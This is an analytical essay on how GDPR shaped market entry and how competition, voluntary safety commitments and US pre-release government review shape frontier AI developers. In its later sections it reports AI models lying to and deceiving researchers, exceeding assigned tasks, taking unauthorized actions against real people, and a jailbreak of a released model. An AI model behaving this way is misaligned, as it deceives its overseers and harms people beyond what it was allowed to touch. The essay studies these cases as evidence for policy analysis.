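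The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 per cent of those from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the law's worldwide reach, but an unrelated cause could also have removed apps everywhere.

### Google's own clear-out

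Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by almost 117,000 in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop. Apple's store had already lost about 8 per cent of its apps before the law took effect, and it lost about 10 per cent over the following quarters.

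Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the important changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They don't discuss the clear-out of outdated apps, so the Oxford objection is strong, and the law probably caused fewer exits than the headline figure suggests.

The objection is weaker for new apps, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's policies can't explain. A maturing market might explain the drop, since the number of new apps had begun to fall on both stores before the law took effect. But developers who knew the law was coming may have contributed to that early decline by holding back new apps.

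### Were the lost apps the intrusive ones?

The apps that disappeared made up a third of the store but only 3.3 per cent of its use. They also tended to be more intrusive. Of the apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 30 per cent left within three months, compared with 16 per cent of the others. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern.

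The figures also count apps rather than firms, so the study cannot show how many developers closed. A small app that was withdrawn may have belonged to a large company.

By the decomposition used earlier, these exits could account for only a small part of the improvement in privacy. Weighted by use, the share of apps asking for a sensitive permission fell from 75 to 71 per cent. Even if every app that left had asked for one, their exit would have lowered the share by only 0.033 × (100 − 75), or about 0.8 percentage points, a fifth of the fall. The rest came from apps that stayed, new apps, and changes in which apps people used.

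New apps became less intrusive. About 50 per cent of those launched before the law asked for a sensitive permission, compared with 44 per cent of those launched afterwards, though part of this fall continued an earlier trend. Permissions are also a crude measure of privacy, because some apps, such as maps, need location data to work, and a permission does not show what the developer does with the data.

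It therefore seems that the apps that left were of little value to users and that their exit did little for privacy. The apps that were never launched were a greater loss, because some would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues put the long-run loss at $28.74 per user a year and, using other studies, valued the reduction in permissions at between $1.13 and $11.25. With their lower estimate of the loss, 17.5 per cent, the cost would be about $16, much closer to the top of that range. They place little weight on the dollar figures.

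### Websites kept the largest suppliers

Websites use other companies' technology to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. Their software visited each site repeatedly, posing as a user in France, and logged the outside companies that the browser contacted.

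Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average site had cut its number of suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose. Concentration in the table is the sum of squared market shares, with each supplier's share based on how many sites used it.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, after 1 week | Concentration, after 1 week | Suppliers per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
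|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | +5.0% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |

Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, almost 99 per cent kept Google. Concentration rose whether or not sites asked their users for consent, so the sites' own choices seem to have caused the increase. The law also created business for privacy-compliance suppliers. Sites' use of them more than doubled by the end of the year, though from a very low level.

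Most of the other changes had faded by then, except in advertising. The recovery is hard to interpret because Johnson and colleagues had no suitable group of unaffected websites for comparison. The number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6 per cent a year, so even after returning to its old level it may have remained below where growth would have taken it. Johnson and colleagues consider the one-week results more reliable. The study also lacks data on prices and closures, so it shows that small suppliers lost customers but not how many went out of business.

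### Did the law or its enforcement favour large firms?

A defender of the GDPR could blame weak enforcement for large firms' advantage. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. In a survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Many websites loaded cookies before users agreed. Large firms could therefore keep collecting data at little risk, and a small supplier gained little by being more careful.

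The timing suggests that the law itself also played a part. Concentration rose within days of the deadline, before regulators had treated anyone leniently or harshly, probably because websites expected large suppliers to be safer. It then fell back in most categories as the industry went without fines. The increase lasted longest in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most. Stricter enforcement might therefore have prolonged it, at least while websites could not tell which small suppliers were complying.

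The French regulator's largest fines went to large firms. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, and the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000 in July 2021.

Apple and Google also act as gatekeepers in the app market. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How Apple and Google shape the practical operation of the GDPR* describes doctoral research, completed in 2026, on how their stores and operating systems influence compliance. A developer that regulators never notice may still need to satisfy Apple or Google, which makes store approval a kind of private licence. Many apps still do not comply with the GDPR.

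### Less investment in young firms

Start-ups often depend on venture capital, money that investors provide in exchange for a share of the company. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS, which published their study, reports in its summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26 per cent relative to American ones after the law took effect. The fall was about 30 per cent for companies up to three years old and 31 per cent for companies that relied more heavily on data. It was larger for companies that sold to consumers than for those that sold to businesses.

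The main weakness is that the law may have affected the comparison group. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Paris, Europe loses a deal and America gains one, so the gap between them grows by two.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes a study of 97,717 deals. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, while deals by EU investors did not fall significantly. The American decline eased over time. Companies raising money for the first time were affected more than those that had raised it before, perhaps because investors knew less about them.

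*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, also compared industries that use more data with industries that use less. This helps to separate the law's effect from other things that affected all European start-ups. In the industries that use more data, financing rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19 per cent. The law therefore seems to have selected against young companies that depended on distant investors. However, the studies count deals, so they do not show how many companies closed or whether those that lost funding would have handled data badly.

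### Lighter duties for smaller firms

The EU is now reducing some of these burdens. In November 2026, the European Parliament approved Omnibus IV, a package that would exempt more firms from keeping records of how they process personal data. The package's new category of company covers firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and either revenue of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million, according to the Czech news report *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (První zprávy, 2026). The European Commission had proposed limits of 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. National governments still have to give formal approval.

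The Commission expected its original limits to cover nearly 38,000 companies and estimated savings of €380 million a year. If both figures refer to the same companies, each would save about €10,000 a year across several areas of law. The basic duties to protect data remain, so the change is unlikely to bring back many of the missing apps.

A company's size is also a poor guide to how much it could harm privacy, since ten people can run an app that tracks millions. The package partly accounts for this. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that firms must still keep records of high-risk processing.

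The Commission proposed broader changes in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, which would also amend the EU's AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. In October 2026, national governments agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the definition of personal data but make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. Such a change could help large companies most, because they already hold the most data. The governments must still negotiate with the Parliament.

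### What carries over to AI developers

The GDPR reduced entry in a market where launching a product cost very little. A fixed compliance cost of $50,000 would double the cost of a $50,000 app but add only 0.01 per cent to the cost of an AI model that takes $500 million to train. Similar duties would therefore deter few frontier developers. The burden would fall mainly on start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and it may be impossible to predict which of those would have succeeded.

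The behaviour of websites is a better guide to frontier AI. A hospital choosing an AI model can't easily check whether the developer obeys the rules, so it may choose the best-known company to be safe. A rule could then increase concentration even if every developer could easily afford to comply. Public test results or certificates that customers trust might help lesser-known developers.

Removing small, intrusive apps had little effect on privacy, but removing small, careless AI developers could matter much more. An app with few users can usually invade only those users' privacy, while a little-used AI model could do great harm if it helped someone build a weapon. But a rule that removes firms because they cannot afford to comply would also remove small, careful developers.

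## AI developers under few binding rules

Unlike app makers under Europe's privacy law, frontier developers are growing large with few legal duties specific to their industry. No American law has required them to get approval before training or releasing a model, although the government has intervened in particular releases. Many of their safety practices began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. California has since required such frameworks from the largest developers.

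The main barrier to entry is money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Founders need very rich backers but no licence, so investors largely decide who enters.

### Who has entered and who has left

| Developer | Founded | Origin | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | London start-up | Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 |
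| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit | Added a profit-making arm in 2019 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Founders left OpenAI | Sold shares to the public in November 2026 |
| Inflection | 2022 | Led by a DeepMind co-founder | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | Led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder | Musk's company SpaceX bought it in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist | Raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product |

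Worries about safety helped create several of these companies. OpenAI's founders did not want Google alone to control powerful AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI to start Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the idea behind Anthropic, which was that a careful company could publish safety techniques for others to copy, and its good practices would attract staff and customers, so rivals would have to match them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

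Inertia theory would predict the founding of companies like these, because people who cannot change an organization's goals or forms of authority may find it easier to start another one. But each new company adds a competitor, and Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

None of the companies in the table closed because of a safety failure. Inflection had raised more than $1 billion before it lost most of its staff to Microsoft, and Amazon hired the founders of another start-up, Adept, in a similar deal the same year. So far, whether a company left the market seems to have depended much more on its access to money and computing power than on how careful it was.

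### Is the market naturally concentrated?

Training a model is a fixed cost, while serving one more customer is cheap by comparison. Suppose AI customers bring in $20 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend $2 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can then support ten developers. If it grew tenfold and training costs stayed the same, it could support a hundred.

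The economist John Sutton showed why an industry may not become less concentrated as its market grows if companies compete by spending on quality. If each developer responds to the larger market by raising its training budget to $20 billion, there is still room for only ten. High training costs are then partly a result of competition.

A leader may also use its own models to improve the next ones. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If AI did much of that work, the developer with the best models could improve them fastest and extend its lead.

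Developers can often copy a rival's discovery for less than the rival spent making it. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Open-weight models also let companies build products without paying for training. Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Many customers can switch developers by changing a few lines of code.

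These arguments are partly about different markets. The market for the best model is probably naturally concentrated, while the market for models a few months behind has room for many more companies. Light regulation therefore does not guarantee many frontier developers, just as lighter certification would not produce many makers of large airliners.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

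A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

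s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

If this formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

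| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more information make disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Information adds risk because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. But if each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

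In this model, when each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety, and the most capable team always wins. The winner is therefore the most careful team. The danger arises because teams adapt to competition by taking less care, so even the winner is less careful than it would otherwise be.

Competition selects for careless teams if teams differ in how seriously they take the danger. Suppose two teams each draw a capability at random between 0 and 2. One always takes full precautions (s = 1), and the other always sets its level of precaution, s, at 0.5. The careless team wins 72 per cent of the time, even though it is no more capable on average.

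The model has one race, one winner and no customers. Real developers release many AI systems, can learn from small accidents and can lose business after a bad release. The model therefore describes a race to build a decisive technology better than it describes ordinary competition to sell AI systems. But many developers believe they are in such a race, and that belief alone could make them behave as the model predicts.

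### Why a weak rule on applications can backfire

For many AI products, one company trains a general model and another adapts it, for example to summarize doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that holding only the second company responsible could make the product less safe. A regulator might want such a rule because the second company knows how people will use the product.

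In a simple version of their model, the provider brings the model to safety level g, and the application maker then raises it to a final level f. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue equally:

- provider's profit: f/2 − g²
- application maker's profit: f/2 − (f − g)²

Without a rule, the application maker adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than it earned. The provider also does best by investing 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5.

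Now suppose the law requires applications to reach 0.4, which they already exceed. The provider can invest nothing in safety, because the application maker will still have to reach 0.4. The provider loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget, so its profit rises while the product becomes less safe.

| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Application maker's profit |
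|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Application must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Application must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and application 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A stricter rule on applications alone raises safety but moves nearly all the cost to the application maker. At 0.6, the application maker earns nothing, so any company with slightly higher costs would leave the market. Such a rule would select among the small companies while increasing the provider's profit.

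Rules that bind both companies can raise safety as well as their profits. Each company would like the other to invest more in safety but can't trust it to do so unless the law requires it. This may explain why some developers ask for regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing application makers, and finds no backfiring. The application makers pay for accidents and can reduce them by collecting more safety data, which they do until the next piece would cost more than it saved. Suppose they stop at 100 units. If the provider supplies 60, each application maker adds 40, and if the provider supplies 30, each adds 70. A rule requiring the provider to supply 90 would leave the total for each application at 100, because the application makers were already filling the gap.

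The disagreement depends on what application makers do when the provider cuts back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, application makers make up the difference only if a rule forces them to, while in Tsoy's they do so without one. A company that makes medical software might be able to collect more examples of bad medical advice, but it could hardly repair a hidden tendency to deceive that arose during training. For faults of that second kind, Laufer and colleagues' model seems closer to the truth.

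Tsoy also found that providers may invest too little in safety without any rule. A provider's safety work helps every customer, but each customer negotiates its fee separately, so the provider collects only part of the benefit. Competition, by contrast, generally leads application makers to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. Minimum standards for either group do not lower safety in this model, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

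Both models have only one provider, so they cannot show whether customers would move to a safer rival. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. An application maker has good reason to pay for a model that gives fewer embarrassing answers, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm others.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that critics later cited this decision against it. Anthropic defended the decision with an argument about selection, saying that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

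The decision fits the race model well. A company founded for safety reasons, with no law compelling it, weakened a burdensome promise because its rivals had not made the same one. The original promise may still have done some good, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors and staff, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share sale went ahead and set a record.

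The signatories include safety researchers, people who want faster AI development, and founders of other AI companies, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how safe Anthropic is. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule that makes products safer can also make the companies richer, so Anthropic's financial interest doesn't determine whether its proposals are good.

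Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026, which was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers could. Anthropic judged that it achieved this in October, almost three months early. A research goal of this kind puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage in a race than a promise to stop.

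### When companies held models back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

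This is the clearest case of a leading developer giving up a finished product without an approval rule forcing it to. But customers would also have disliked these faults, since businesses do not want an agent that lies about its work or opens accounts without permission. The case shows that markets can reward caution about faults that customers would notice, but it is weaker evidence that they reward caution about dangers to outsiders. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

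Other pauses came after warning signs. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and evaluations after its agents acted without authorization. OpenAI had paused some work in August over cybersecurity risks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

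Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had therefore paused, at least in part. A company that pauses releases loses sales, but it can keep developing models and using them internally. In the race model, it would lose some of its lead only if it slowed development.

### What outside reviewers could see

Companies' own accounts of their caution need checking. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently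 ruling out misalignment". They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

A developer whose safety depends on its models' limited capabilities becomes more dangerous as the models improve, even if its conduct stays the same. The review therefore supports Anthropic's claim about the risk in mid-2026, but does not show that the company's safety culture would keep later models safe.

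METR had wider access for its next assessment, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the company's recent policy changes. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether such a change improves the measure or weakens the commitment when the company sets the threshold, can change it, and decides whether its models have crossed it.

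Competition also limits what outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support for keeping capabilities secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for customers to reward safety.

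Comparisons between companies are rougher. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers a D or lower. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic. His signature is consistent with the grade, because a company can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough.

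METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The developers that stay out of such assessments may have the most to hide, as may the banks that stayed out of the honesty experiments.

### Why selection is hard to see among so few firms

The three developers with the best grades in 2025 also had the strongest public models in December 2026. If grades were unrelated to success, the chance of the same three out of eight developers leading both rankings would be 1 in 56. But these companies were already leaders when the institute graded them, and rich companies can afford more safety staff and longer reports. The match could mean that safety helped them succeed, or that they could spend more on safety because they were already successful.

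No comparison like the one among Texas oil companies exists for frontier AI. The industry's few developers watch and copy one another, so a new entrant can change the industry mainly by influencing its rivals.

Suppose two developers each have half the market and a safety score of 0.5. A new company with a score of 0.7 enters, and each of the three then has a third of the market. If the older companies copy its practices and rise to 0.6, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If they respond to the extra competition by cutting their safety to 0.4, the average stays at 0.5.

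The decomposition used earlier attributes about 0.07 to the entrant in both cases and counts the rest as changes among the older companies, even though the entrant caused those changes too. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Anthropic's critics is about which case is closer to what happened after 2021, and nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

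## Government review of AI models before release: the United States and China

Until 2026, American frontier developers decided for themselves when to release a model. Then the federal government began to intervene in particular releases, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale. Officials insist that no developer needs their permission. China openly requires companies to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, but many companies there still develop models.

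### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave federal departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

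- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help to choose those partners, which would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for AI models. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. After waiting 30 days, a developer could legally release its model, but could not use the order to make officials finish a test or explain a result.

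The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model and relies on existing budgets. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Government testers already knew the largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to their major new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That familiarity may help these companies, as it helps repeat applicants at the FDA.

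### Anthropic's models leave the market

Ten days after the order, the US government told Anthropic in a letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

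The letter did not describe the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government has not published its side, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account.

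Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, but cooperating with one set of officials did not protect it from another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to Cyber Security News, the department relied on a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it had never before used against an AI model on general sale. The act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. The executive order's promise not to create a licence did not limit these older powers.

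On 27 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Three days later, the Commerce Secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic added software to detect and block dangerous cyber requests. MeriTalk also reports that some routine coding tasks would go to a different model while Anthropic refined the new filters.

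The suspension therefore changed an existing firm's behavior but did not remove any firm from the industry. Neither side has published test results from before and after, so it is unknown whether the suspension made Fable safer.

Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument. But if no developer can prevent every jailbreak, as Anthropic suspects, officials can find a reason to suspend whichever model they choose.

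### OpenAI agrees to wait

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. On 26 June, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reports that Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

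OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). It also said such a process should not become the long-term default. Its technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. The wide release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

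The official's reply describes the executive order correctly, but firms may still feel unable to skip the review, which would make it de facto licensing. Suppose a month's review costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales, while a suspension like Anthropic's would cost it $2 billion. Taking part is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a suspension by more than 5 percentage points (100/2,000). Anthropic's experience made suspension look like a real danger, although it also showed that cooperation does not guarantee a developer will avoid one.

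Critics on both left and right call the result a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls it "de facto licensing" in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, prefers the term "soft compliance". She argues in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

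However, nobody has yet observed what happens to a developer that declines a review. One refusal without consequences would weaken the critics' case considerably.

### The unpublished framework

Officials met the order's deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, the White House discussed it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that various smaller companies also attended. But smaller and open-source developers have generally not taken part in the administration's discussions, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)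 reports that uninvited firms do not know what the framework contains.

Outsiders know about the review mainly from people who attended. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art abilities" or "a risk to national security". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials share the review, and no single office runs it.

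The administration asked developers for versions close to release rather than early ones. This saves testers from studying a model that may change, but a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone in government examined it. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was involved in the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer.

Twenty-eight organizations, including conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. But it argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could distort the market, let those companies capture the regulator, and entrench their models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework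 close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a related worry that firms may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

In August, the White House declined to comment on the secrecy, and it still says publicly that participation is voluntary. It has good reasons to hide part of the process. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do well on them, and a list of the abilities that worry the NSA would interest foreign attackers. These reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model, the documents a developer must supply or the name of the official who decides.

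So far, the review has hurt the leaders more than their challengers. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers known to have lost sales, and the framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced models. The coalition fears what will happen when a challenger catches up. Banks could plan for the $10 billion threshold, though some chose to stay below it, but an AI developer cannot plan for a threshold that is classified. It may learn only late in a model's development that it needs secure facilities and a month of government testing.

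*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let it review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies". The institute is a useful outside check. In the summer, it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests.

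Pressure to publish the rules continued through the autumn. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under freedom of information law to obtain the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

### The exemption for open models

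*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's vetting framework exempts models that anyone can download. The exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, so it appears to cover Chinese companies as well as American ones.

An exemption should help companies that are trying to catch up, because they can release models without waiting. But some of them fear it will hurt them, because customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Websites made a similar choice under Europe's privacy law, when they kept the largest suppliers and dropped small ones. The American review differs because the government publishes no list of models that have passed, so customers may never know which ones took part.

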